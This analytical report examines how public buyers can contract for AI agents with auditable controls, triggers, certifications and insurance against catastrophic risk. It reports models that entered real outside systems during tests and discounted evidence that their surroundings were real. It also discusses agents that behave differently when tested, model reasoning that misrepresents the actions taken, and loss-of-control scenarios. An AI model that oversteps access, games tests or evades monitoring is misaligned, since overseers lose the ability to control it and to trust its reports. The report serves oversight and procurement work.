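In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares gave a reason to expect little overlap. He argued that an AI system's capabilities are likely to carry over to new situations much better than its alignment, meaning its tendency to pursue the goals its developers intended. Methods that work on today's models could then fail just when models become dangerous. If he is right, an agent's clean record in 2027 is poor evidence of how its successor will behave in 2030.

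Both views seem partly right, depending on the control.

| Control | Present harm that justifies it | When it could fail against a much more capable system |
|---|---|---|
| Access only to necessary databases | Leaked or altered records | The agent finds a software flaw that gives it wider access |
| Stop command and a manual fallback | Faulty batches, outages | The agent has already acted outside the office's systems |
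| Logs that the agent cannot edit | Disputes, fraud | The agent acts faster than anyone reads them |
| Accuracy test on sample letters | Wrong decisions | The model behaves differently when it detects a test |

The first three measures limit what the agent can do or record what it does, whatever its reasons. They should hold in more scenarios than the accuracy test, which relies on the agent behaving in use as it did on the samples.

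The incidents of summer 2026 help test this argument. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed cases of models entering companies' systems during tests.

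Properly configured network isolation would probably have prevented these incidents, and any security team would demand it anyway because of ordinary attacks. This supports the case for overlap. But the models were not trying to hide anything, so the incidents don't show that the same isolation would hold against a system that was. Even expert developers can apparently get a basic control wrong, so a small office using the same control should not assume it will do better.

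Even where one control protects against both present harms and rarer, larger ones, the present harms may justify buying too little of it. An office that loses $20,000 a year to an agent's mistakes can defend spending about that much to prevent them. Protection against a rare and far larger loss could cost ten times as much, and the officer would need a separate argument for the extra spending. Flood planning on the Thames has a similar gap. The Environment Agency expects London to need a barrier with locks and a second set of gates by 2120, but current projections of sea level rise don't justify building it now.

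### From if-then commitments to contract terms

Xavier sensibly proposes that public bodies adopt safeguards immediately against harms already documented, and use thresholds and triggers for those still emerging. He builds on an idea from AI developers' safety policies, which Holden Karnofsky described in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model reaches a specified capability, the developer must either have specified protections in place or delay the model.

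An if-then commitment of this kind is a developer's promise about its own conduct. The developer usually chooses the threshold, runs the test and can rewrite the policy, and the buyer is not a party to the commitment. Xavier's framework adapts the idea for buyers. Certain capabilities, patterns of incidents or signs of misuse would automatically trigger tighter access, independent review, more human oversight or suspension. Senior officials would approve the thresholds, and a monitoring team would track how long AI systems can work alone and which tools they can use.

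The framework is structured like the Thames plan but, unlike that plan, has no values for its thresholds. Xavier acknowledges that he has not tested it empirically. A public body that adopts it would be running the first trial, and should record every time a trigger goes off and every incident that fails to set one off.

An AI contract has three natural places for triggers:

- Renewal years work like the Thames reviews. The officer checks the indicators on a fixed date and decides whether to continue.
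- A reopening clause obliges the parties to renegotiate named terms if a named event happens, such as a change of model.
- A suspension right lets the buyer pause the agent at once while it finds out what has happened.

A reopening clause must not turn the purchase into something bidders never competed for. The buyer can avoid this by asking for two prices at the start, so that all bidders compete on both. Bidders could price the third option year once with staff reviewing a sample of the agent's decisions and once with staff approving every decision. The contract would state which condition triggers the stricter version.

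Lead times matter as much here as on the Thames. Suppose a new competition takes nine months and running the old and new systems together takes another three. An officer who wants to be free to drop the agent in December 2029, when the third option year would begin, has to start the competition by December 2028, when the second option comes up for renewal. The check on whether to drop the agent therefore has to happen a year before the renewal it concerns.

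The faster something grows, the earlier the trigger has to go off. For a quantity that doubles at a steady rate, the calculation is:

trigger level = limit ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the office decides that its staff can't properly check work that would take a person more than 40 hours. With METR's doubling time of 131 days and a lead time of one year, the trigger level is 40 ÷ 6.9, or about 6 hours. METR's estimate for an early Claude Mythos Preview was well above that in March 2026, so for software work the office would have reached this trigger before signing the contract. For comparison, at the rate since 1990 the sea at Southend would rise only about 11 cm during the Barrier's 30-year lead time.

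If the office can instead switch to a manual process within a week, the trigger level rises to about 38 hours. Cutting the lead time from a year to a week would help the officer far more than any improvement in forecasting would. This is a strong reason to pay for a working fallback and regular exports of the office's data, even though both will look wasteful while the agent performs well.

### What a trigger needs

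The Thames plan and the AI examples point to four conditions:

- The buyer can observe the event, preferably without relying on the supplier's goodwill.
- The buyer learns of it early enough to act.
- A particular person has a duty to act.
- That person has an alternative to carrying on.

The test incidents met the first condition only after the developers disclosed them. Anthropic's disclosures ran from 30 July to 9 September, so a buyer with a trigger tied to public reports could have acted in August. Many buyers would first have had to find out whether their agent used one of the models involved, which a reseller may not know. A useful trigger would therefore require the supplier to answer within a few days, and would restrict the agent's access to outside systems until the supplier did.

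It is unclear whether any buyer suspended, renegotiated or declined to renew a contract because of the incidents. According to The Next Web, the European Commission had responded by mid-October, asking Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Doing nothing may have been reasonable for an ordinary buyer, since the incidents happened in the developers' tests and not in customers' offices. But a buyer with no agreed trigger had to judge from news reports whether to act, and then find a contract clause that allowed it.

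A developer's own risk rating summarises evidence that buyers can't see, but using it as a trigger makes the contract depend on the judgement of a company with a stake in the result. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, but said the evidence could still support the lower rating. That close judgement would have triggered a contract clause tied to the rating. If enough contracts had such clauses, the company would also have a financial reason to choose the lower rating next time.

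An officer couldn't easily check the rating either. The forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes Anthropic's August report as 186 pages long, with separate models for misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Outside reviewers can help, but they need time. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report in May. Its review of the misalignment section in the August report came out on 20 October, 97 days after the end of the period the report covered. If task length doubles every 131 days, it grows by about two-thirds in 97 days.

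METR's October conclusions are more worrying for triggers than the delay. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A trigger tied to those methods could therefore fail to fire as the risk rose. And if limited capability keeps the risk low, that protection weakens as models become more capable.

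Broader outside monitoring might help. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that they use internally. The pilot covered a single month. If METR or a public institute repeated the assessment on a fixed schedule, contracts could refer to its findings instead of each developer's assessment of itself.

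The duty to act needs to be drafted as carefully as the signal. If a clause says only that the buyer "may" suspend the agent, the official who suspends it takes the blame for the stoppage, and the studies of water managers suggest that many would rather wait. The contract could instead have the agent pause when the trigger goes off and restart only when a named official signs for it. Someone would then have to defend the decision to carry on. This would also make false alarms more disruptive, so it suits agents that the office can do without for a few days.

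The record of Barrier closures is noisy, which suggests requiring stronger evidence for responses that are harder to reverse. One serious incident should be enough to reduce an agent's permissions for a week, because the office can restore them. Ending the contract should require a sustained pattern of incidents or a confirmed cause.

None of this helps with a risk that nobody can reliably detect. For such a risk, the officer can start with tight limits, agree what evidence would justify loosening them, and keep them until that evidence exists. For example, an agent might begin with no access to systems outside the office and gain it only after an independent body has tested how that model behaves on such systems.

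## Catastrophic scenarios as controls that can be audited and insured

Independent auditors test an agent for specific controls, because "no loss of control" is too vague to check. A control is a safeguard that an outsider can confirm is present and working. One example is a stop command. Another is a rule that a person must approve every payment above $1,000, provided the office keeps records of the approvals. To derive controls from a catastrophic scenario, analysts break it into a sequence of events and look for a safeguard at each step.

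### Breaking a scenario into links

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) uses a method called risk pathway modelling to trace six risks, from biological weapons to war between states. Each pathway leads from a hazard (a potential source of harm) to an event and then to a consequence. Where possible, Chin treats a model's capability as the hazard. The same capability can also do good, but this way the pathway starts with something developers already test for.

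In the cyberattack pathway, the hazard is a model that can attack computer systems. A developer releases it, a malicious person uses it in an attack, and the attack can damage critical infrastructure and disrupt supply chains. Chin cites as a precedent Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly disabled 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2010, probably without help from modern AI. Safeguards can reduce the model's capabilities, strengthen the target's defences or limit the damage afterwards.

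Chin doesn't specify controls for a particular buyer. The table extends the pathway to an office that buys an agent and connects it to the office's records.

| Link | Possible control | Who operates it | Evidence for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a model that can attack computer systems | Reduce the capability or restrict access | Developer | Capability test results |
| A malicious person gets to use it | Identity checks on customers, monitoring for misuse | Developer, sometimes the supplier | Customer checks, records of closed accounts |
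| The attacker gets into the office's systems | Prompt security updates; agent has access only to necessary databases | Supplier and buyer | Update records, permission settings, an authorised test attack |
| The attack stops the office's work | Backups and a manual fallback | Buyer | A timed recovery drill |
| Attacks on many offices interrupt public services | None within one purchase | Governments, infrastructure operators | None the buyer can supply |

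The office has the most influence over the middle links of the chain. It needs the developer's cooperation for the first two and can do almost nothing about the last.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) recommends a similar diagram called a bow tie, which shows a risk's causes and consequences and the preventive and reactive controls for it. In the table, the first three controls are preventive and the fourth is reactive. Koessler and Schuett value the bow tie for its simplicity but warn that techniques borrowed from other industries will not be sufficient for catastrophic AI risks.

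A set of safeguards can look stronger than it is. Suppose two controls each fail one time in ten. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both fail only one time in a hundred. But if a more capable model can defeat both in the same way, both fail almost one time in ten. Chin assigns no probabilities to the pathways, and each pathway shows only one way the risk could unfold.

### From a link to evidence

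A control also needs a test and a record of the result. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies AI agents and sells insurance for them, described this process to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The example in AIUC's *Response to Consultation* is hypothetical and has five parts:

1. The risk is that an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool.
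2. The control objective is that the agent can use only approved tools, within the limits set for its task.
3. The evidence that the control exists includes the tool settings, the transaction limits and a record of every tool call. Some institutions would add human approval for sensitive actions.
4. An independent assessor tests whether the agent takes unauthorised actions or reaches restricted data.
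5. A report gives the pass mark, the findings, the repairs and the remaining risk. The institution then decides whether to accept that risk.

This works because everyone can recognise and count unauthorised refunds. The second step is much harder to write for loss of human oversight, since people could keep approving an agent's actions long after they had stopped understanding them. An auditor can count the approvals, but would have to interview staff or plant errors to find out whether anyone was paying attention.

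AIUC also argues that testing only the underlying model can't show whether an office has adequate controls, because that depends on the agent's tools, permissions and human approval points. A developer's safety tests therefore don't replace an audit of the product as installed. Even that audit covers only a few links in Chin's chain.

### The Catastrophic Risk Annex

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that runs an assurance programme for cloud services, has made the most direct attempt to write auditable controls for catastrophic scenarios. It announced the project, the Catastrophic Risk Annex, in April 2026 through its CSAI Foundation. The scenarios involve loss of human oversight, uncontrolled system behaviour and other large-scale, irreversible consequences for society, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control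 Plane* (2026). The announcement limits the project to what assessors can test in systems already in use.

The CSAI Foundation's *Catastrophic Risk Annex* calls Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that supports AI safety work, the "founding benefactor". Coefficient Giving also funded Chin's paper under its former name, Open Philanthropy. The money lets the Foundation work on risks that no customer has asked it to address, but it also means the project's existence is not evidence of buyer demand.

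The Annex will extend the AI Controls Matrix, the Alliance's general catalogue of AI safeguards. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the current version, which has 247 control objectives in 18 domains. It comes with separate guidance for model providers, application providers, customers and others, which should help when a reseller and a developer each assume the other is responsible. One domain, with 13 controls, covers the security of the model itself, including theft of its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and hidden instructions in the material it reads. Much of the rest is ordinary security, such as control of buildings, staff and encryption keys.

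The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) describes a project in four phases. The team plans to identify the existing controls that matter most for catastrophic risk, write new ones where there are gaps, and specify evidence and tests for each.

| Phase | Dates | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | June to September 2026 | Write the controls, a catalogue of high-risk scenarios and the evidence requirements |
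| 2 | October to December 2026 | Develop tests that different assessors can apply consistently |
| 3 | January to June 2027 | Run pilot assessments with AI labs, cloud providers and other companies; train assessors |
| 4 | July to December 2027 | Publish registry entries, comparisons between organisations and a report on the state of such controls |

The first phase was due to end in September, but the CSAI Foundation appears to have published no controls. In August, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) described three undated phases, beginning with developing the controls. The project page now puts drafting in 2026–2027 and pilot audits in 2027, but still has the project finishing in December 2027. In late November 2026, the Foundation listed the project as "advancing". The three newest publications on its home page were about automated security testing, organising security teams and handling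 software flaws.

An officer who signs a contract in December 2026 therefore can't require compliance with the Annex. If the project finishes on time, the final version will appear as that contract's base year ends, so the renewal in late 2028 is probably the first that could make full use of it. The officer could include a clause that reopens the contract's terms when the Annex is published. Requiring a firm promise to comply would be unwise, because suppliers can't estimate the cost of controls that haven't been written yet.

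The published plan names three types of control: limits on autonomy, governance of the tools an agent can use, and containment. The evidence would include logs from the running system, results from red teams (people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses) and incident drills. Assessors would check whether approval steps work, whether stop and rollback mechanisms work under pressure, and whether monitoring detects unexpected behaviour.

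Drills are probably the most convincing evidence on that list. An assessor can time how long the agent takes to halt after a stop command, and the buyer can repeat the drill after every model change.

Another example on the list is verifying that human approval "cannot be bypassed," which no test can show. Suppose assessors make 300 varied attempts and the approval step holds every time. If its true failure rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If an office's agent reached that step 1,000 times a day, a 1% failure rate would let through about ten unapproved actions daily. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence, the assessors would need about three million attempts without a failure. Even that assumes the attempts resemble what will happen in use, which may not hold for a future attacker or a more capable model. The control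 should therefore state how many attempts, and of what kinds, the approval step must withstand.

### Questionnaires, registries and certificates

Few corporate buyers will read 247 control objectives. They are more likely to come across them in a supplier questionnaire, such as the 320-question one that Bregkou says accompanies the matrix. At ten minutes a question, a supplier's staff would need about 53 hours to complete it, and they would have to start again for every customer with a different form. A public registry lets a supplier answer once for all customers. The Alliance's registry, STAR for AI, has one level for self-assessment and another for third-party audit.

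A self-assessment is only as reliable as the supplier's answers. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* describes an AI tool the Alliance offers to grade cloud suppliers' self-assessments. Members can resubmit as often as they like, and others up to ten times. A supplier that passes gets a badge, but the detailed report goes privately to the supplier. A buyer who sees the badge can't tell whether the supplier fixed its systems between attempts or just reworded its answers.

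Several other documents cover different parts of the problem. They sound alike, so a procurement officer needs to know what each one is about.

| Document | What it covers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| STAR for AI Level 1 | The supplier's answers about its AI controls | The supplier |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | AI controls | A third-party auditor |
| SOC 2 | The supplier's general service controls | An auditor, under rules from a US accountants' body |
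| ISO 42001 | How the company manages its AI work | An accredited certification body |
| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent | AIUC tests it; an auditor accredited by AIUC reviews the evidence |

AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, comes closest to covering what an officer buying an agent wants to know. AIUC launched it in 2025 and raised $15 million that year from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025). The certification has over 50 controls in six domains, with annual audits and quarterly technical retests (Zeltser, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*).

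Buyers can't rely on the certificate alone, though. Bregkou compared AIUC-1 with the AI Controls Matrix and found that AIUC-1 has no equivalent for 104 of the matrix's 247 controls. AIUC deliberately leaves 97 of those, such as physical security and business continuity, to general security certificates. The remaining seven are specific to AI. They include drills for AI incidents and a list of a service's components, from which a buyer might learn whose model is inside a reseller's product.

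Buyers also need to check what the certificate covers. According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent, tools and data to submit. Zeltser advises buyers to check which model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly retest. Otherwise an officer could rely on an audit of an agent that answers telephone enquiries when buying one that writes to a payments database.

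AIUC's list of changes that should lead to reassessment includes a new model version, new tools, wider permissions, altered monitoring and a larger scale of use. A buyer could use the list almost unchanged as triggers for a retest, though the contract would have to specify who pays for the retest.

It is unclear how many companies ask for any of these documents. Bregkou counts controls and questions but not the buyers who use them. Zeltser says corporate buyers are starting to ask how their suppliers handle security, and thinks buyer demand would be the clearest reason to seek AIUC-1, but doesn't estimate how common that demand is. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, has said that its partners need the certification, but it said so while announcing its own certificate. Counting the buyers who send questionnaires would not show whether the answers affect anything, and the study of US cities suggests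 that they may not. A survey would be more useful if it measured how often an answer led a buyer to reject a product or change a contract.

### Insurance as a second route

Insurance could encourage controls even if no officer asked for them. If an insurer charged less to cover agents with a tested stop command, suppliers would have a financial reason to build and test one.

So far, insurers have mostly limited their exposure to AI losses. Older policies often covered these losses without mentioning AI, for example when a data breach involved an AI system. The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers now want to define what they cover, and that they add exclusions more often than explicit coverage. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for the US industry, introduced a generative AI exclusion for commercial general liability policies. Many companies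 rely on those policies to cover outsiders' claims for injury or damage.

By April, US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies, according to a press report cited in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the US think tank CSIS. CSIS describes this as regulating "by withdrawal". An exclusion may make a company more careful, since the company will bear the loss itself, but it doesn't specify which safeguards to adopt.

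Some insurers sell AI cover separately. One arrangement described by Reinsurance News offers $25 million or more in cover per organisation for losses from inaccurate outputs, poor performance or the actions of autonomous agents when there has been no cyberattack. AIUC links cover to its certificate, and Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* quotes its chief executive on the risks of hallucinations (false statements by the AI), unauthorised actions, data leaks and security flaws.

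These can all happen to one customer at a time, which makes them much easier to price. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, and each has a 2% chance a year of causing a $50,000 loss (all figures are invented). The insurer expects 200 claims, or $10 million. If the losses are unrelated, the number of claims will rarely exceed 240. A premium of $1,200 per agent covers 240 claims, and after a year or two the insurer can tell from the actual claims whether the 2% was about right.

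Now suppose that all 10,000 agents use the same model, and a single flaw could cause a $50,000 loss at every one of them in the same week. That would cost $500 million, about 42 years of premiums. The fair annual charge for this risk is $500 per agent if its probability is 1 in 100 a year, and $5 if it is 1 in 10,000. Ten years without such an event would do little to show which probability is right, because the chance of that is 90% in the first case and 99.9% in the second. An insurer that charges $5 when the fair charge is $500 may therefore go bankrupt before it discovers the error.

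Insurers cover hurricanes and earthquakes, which also produce many claims at once, but they have long records of these disasters and can spread policies across regions. Policies for AI agents in different regions may depend on the same model. An insurer would have to spread its business across developers instead, and only a few companies develop the leading models.

AIUC seems aware of this difficulty. It suggested to the Financial Stability Board that institutions and authorities should track how many institutions depend on the same model or platform, the value and speed of the transactions an agent can make, and how long it would take to detect and reverse its errors. A single buyer can measure all of these except the first, which an insurer or regulator would have to collect.

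Repeated errors can also cause disputes, because losses from an AI tool that keeps making the same error could count as one claim or as many, as Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan point out for the law firm Slaughter and May. Suppose an agent makes a $40,000 error 50 times, for a total loss of $2 million, and the policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, both per claim. If the errors count as one claim, the insurer pays $1 million. If they count as 50 claims, each falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. An officer who relies on a supplier's insurance should find out which reading the policy supports.

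The limits are far too low for harm on the scale of a society. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty software update stopped roughly 8.5 million computers, was well short of a catastrophe, yet a $25 million payout spread over those machines would come to about $3 each. Higher limits would help only up to a point, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company is worth $200 million, its owners lose the same amount whether it causes $200 million of harm or $20 billion, so they have little reason to buy cover for the difference.

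*Downwind of the Labs* (Mogull, 2026) compares the test incidents of summer 2026 to industrial accidents. Mogull, the Cloud Security Alliance's chief analyst, argues that chemical companies buy insurance to protect their own finances, whereas governments regulate chemical plants to protect the people who live nearby. This slightly understates what liability insurance does for outsiders, since it pays those who are injured up to the policy limit. But Mogull seems right about losses beyond that limit, which outsiders bear themselves.

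### What remains of a catastrophic scenario

The table shows how much of each of Chin's six risks an audit commissioned by a buyer could cover. The last two columns are this report's judgement about purchasing, not part of Chin's analysis.

| Risk | Chin's example of a consequence | What an auditor could check | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | Mass injury and death | The developer's customer checks, if it allows access | Misuse by the developer's other customers; readiness for a pandemic |
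| Cyberattack | Compromised infrastructure | Permissions, updates, recovery drills | Attacks through offices without these controls |
| Sudden loss of control | Human extinction | Approval steps, stop command and containment in this office | What the developer trains and how it uses models internally |
| Gradual loss of control | People lose autonomy | Whether staff can still do the work without the agent | The combined effect of many employers replacing staff |
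| Environmental damage | Harm from carbon emissions | The energy sources of the data centres | Growth in total demand |
| Geopolitical conflict | War | Very little | The race between states |

Of the scenarios, cyberattack translates best into controls that can be audited and insured, partly because companies have audited computer security for decades. Translating sudden loss of control this way leaves out its most important part. Chin puts the safeguards against it mainly upstream, for instance in halting development as models approach dangerous levels of automated research, and a buyer's auditor has no power to do that. In the loss-of-control story by Wasil and colleagues, the danger also begins inside the developer.

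Chin's distinction between linear and non-linear pathways explains some of the other losses. In a linear pathway, one event leads to the next, so blocking a link can stop the harm. In a non-linear pathway, harm comes from interactions between parts that may each work as intended. Chin classes gradual loss of control and geopolitical conflict as non-linear, and cites the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control. In less than half an hour, a large sell order set off further selling by high-speed trading programs, and US shares lost almost $1 trillion in value before recovering. Auditors who examined each program separately might have passed them all.

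An auditor could still reduce the damage from such interactions by requiring limits that apply whatever the cause, such as a cap on an agent's hourly transactions. If enough buyers imposed a cap, a chain reaction would spread more slowly. But somebody would have to coordinate the buyers, and each one would see a slower agent and no obvious benefit.

The Annex could recover some of the missing material if its pilot assessments at AI labs examine how developers use their models internally. The plan includes labs, but its focus on systems in production could leave out models still in training. Whether the Foundation covers those models will matter more for catastrophic risk than how many controls it writes.

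### False assurance

If auditors can check only part of a scenario, a certificate could lead buyers to believe that the whole scenario has been dealt with. An office might then give a certified agent permissions it would have refused an uncertified one, in which case the certificate would have increased the risk.

AIUC-1 adds to this concern because AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that obtain them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it also works with suppliers to close gaps before testing. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. Suppliers also choose their auditors, who want repeat business.

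AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if a certified agent failed. That is a reasonable answer for refunds and data leaks, where claims would soon expose a lax standard. It is much weaker for a catastrophe, because the policy limit caps AIUC's losses and there may be no claims until it is too late to correct the standard.

The evidence behind a certificate is also probably weakest for the most serious harms. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some controls in two of the six domains, Safety and Society. An auditor might accept a written policy against dangerous uses without any test of whether the agent follows it.

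AIUC itself identifies another source of false assurance, which is that some organisations keep a model's displayed reasoning and treat it as an explanation of what the model did. That reasoning may not match the steps the model took, so AIUC recommends keeping records of inputs, tool calls, permissions, approvals and results instead. This is good advice for catastrophic scenarios too, since a record of actions remains useful even if the model's account of them is false.

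Supporters of partial tests can answer that the alternative is usually no test, and that buyers will purchase agents anyway. Even a poor test can be worth something. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 agents have a dangerous flaw, and a test passes 95% of the sound agents and 60% of the dangerous ones. Of the 915 agents that pass, 60 are dangerous, so the chance that a passing agent has the flaw is about 7%, down from 10% before the test.

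The benefit disappears if the buyer relaxes its controls too much. If the office gives the certified agent access to twice as many records, so that the flaw could do twice the harm, the expected harm is about 30% higher than with an untested agent and the original access. And if the flaw is a tendency to behave well only during tests, dangerous agents will pass as often as sound ones, so a pass doesn't justify relaxing any controls.

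Partial tests seem better than none, provided that buyers use them more to reject agents than to trust them. A failed stop drill is strong evidence against a product, even if the other tests missed something. A pass justifies granting only the permissions that the assessors tested, and only for the version they tested. Registries would be more useful if they displayed unexamined scenarios as prominently as the controls that passed, though suppliers would have little reason to volunteer this information.

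Mogull's advice to companies that run agents suits whatever remains untested. The advice is to isolate the agent as if it were hostile, monitor it without relying on its own logs, and keep a way to stop it that doesn't need its cooperation.

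## What government AI contracts require

An office can isolate an agent and monitor it independently only if the supplier's product allows it, and most private buyers have to negotiate for this. A government can write the terms itself and refuse to buy from anyone who rejects them. In the United States, safety groups told officials in 2024 what they wanted, and the government has since issued purchasing rules and a standard contract clause for AI. Officials wrote the clause mainly to protect government data, but parts of it could also help reduce catastrophic risk.

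### What two safety groups asked for

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets rules for how federal agencies use and buy technology. In March 2024 it issued a memorandum on agencies' use of AI and asked the public how agencies should buy it. Two of the submissions, both from 29 April, dealt with catastrophic risk.

One proposal came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of AI smarter than people. MIRI (2024) wanted rules that would still be adequate for future systems, such as AI that automates research in government laboratories or controls critical infrastructure. Because nobody had a good way to tell which models were dangerous, it proposed that agencies treat any model as potentially dangerous if its training took more than 10^26 floating point operations, the basic calculations a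 computer performs. The threshold would fall over time, because developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computing.

Before buying such a model, an agency would need good answers to three questions:

- How could the system cause harm on the scale of a society, and why should anyone believe the list is complete?
- Why do the tests measure the capabilities that matter?
- How close did the testers get to the most the model can do?

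The supplier and the agency would assess the risks independently, since the supplier knows more about the system but has a reason to play the risks down. If the answers were inadequate, the agency should not buy the system. MIRI acknowledged that the testing methods of 2024 might not allow anyone to answer, so its proposal could have amounted to a ban on buying the most powerful models.

The first question has the same weakness as a requirement to prevent loss of control, because no supplier can prove that a list of possible harms is complete. The third is more practical, because a supplier can report how long its testers spent trying to get a model to perform at its best and what tools they gave it, and an officer can compare bidders' answers.

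The other submission, *Government Procurement of AI* (Hampton, 2024), came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It focused on gaps in OMB's memorandum. The largest was an exemption for national security systems, where failures could do the most harm and secrecy leaves fewer people to notice flaws. MIRI also wanted these systems covered.

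Hampton also proposed that agencies define an "operational design domain" for each purchase, which lists the users, functions and conditions they want the system for. Agencies would favour bids that reduced risk within that domain and would prohibit use outside it. A procurement officer could draft this without forecasting AI progress. For example, the contract could let an AI agent answer letters about parking permits but bar it from handling appeals.

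### What the budget office adopted

OMB issued its first memorandum on buying AI in autumn 2024. In April 2025, it replaced its 2024 memoranda with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. The table compares the 2024 requests with the newer rules.

| Request in 2024 | From | Memoranda of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra scrutiny above 10^26 operations | MIRI | No threshold based on computing; the strictest rules depend on how an agency uses the AI |
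| No purchase without evidence of safety | MIRI | Testing and an impact assessment before deployment, for "high-impact" uses only |
| Independent assessments by supplier and agency | MIRI | A review by someone in the agency who was not directly involved in developing the system |
| Cover national security systems | Both | Still exempt |
| Cover AI with a "material influence" on a decision | Future of Life Institute | Only AI that is a "principal basis" for the decision |
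| Let OMB approve waivers, with a right of appeal | Future of Life Institute | The agency's own chief AI officer grants waivers and reports them to OMB |
| Reports at least every six months | Future of Life Institute | Yearly lists of AI uses; compliance plans every two years |

OMB's March 2024 memorandum already required impact assessments, testing and independent evaluation, so the partial matches don't show that the submissions had any influence.

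The first row probably matters most for long-range risk. Under M-25-21, a use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agent that controls a dam would qualify, but one that drafts routine letters would not, however capable its model became. MIRI's threshold would have applied to both agents if they used the same large model. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as models grow. The leading models have probably all passed 10^26 operations by now, so it would no longer distinguish the exceptional ones.

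The fifth row leaves a loophole when an official approves or rejects applications after reading an agent's recommendation. Even if the official follows the recommendation 98% of the time, the agency could argue that the official's judgement is the principal basis for the decision and skip the safeguards. Hampton's wording would have covered the agent, because its recommendation markedly affects the outcome.

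M-25-22 also leaves out AI embedded in common commercial products. According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, one factor in deciding whether a product qualifies is whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. A word processor with an AI assistant could therefore be exempt even if the assistant can read every document in the office.

### Three versions of one clause

The memoranda set rules for agencies, but only its contract binds a supplier. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts from which other agencies order goods and services, so one clause in them can apply across much of the government. The wording of GSA's AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, changed a great deal between March and October 2026.

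| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts where a large language model processes government data | Purchases of AI in which such a model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Companies bound below the main contractor | Anyone who provides, runs or licenses the AI | Companies in listed roles, such as developer or integrator | Subcontractors that handle government data |
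| Foreign AI | Banned | Preference for US companies | Exceptions for fully open models and open-source components |
| "Unbiased AI principles" | Listed in full, with diversity policies as an example of dogma | Listed, without that example | Mostly gone; "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy |
| Suspension by the government | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |

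GSA published the first draft on 6 March and later extended the two-week comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) opened a second round on 17 June, with comments due by 3 August. GSA received more than 75, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

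The terms in the March draft most relevant to catastrophic risk would probably have increased that risk. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government a licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's or developer's own policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* connects the draft's timing to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over similar terms.

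Developers' usage policies are one of the few safeguards near the start of Chin's cyberattack pathway, where a malicious person tries to use a capable model. Under the March draft, an agency employee, or anyone who stole that employee's password, could have got answers that the developer would refuse to other customers. Officials can reasonably argue that laws, rather than a company's policy, should limit what agencies do. But many laws predate these capabilities, so a lawful use can still be unsafe.

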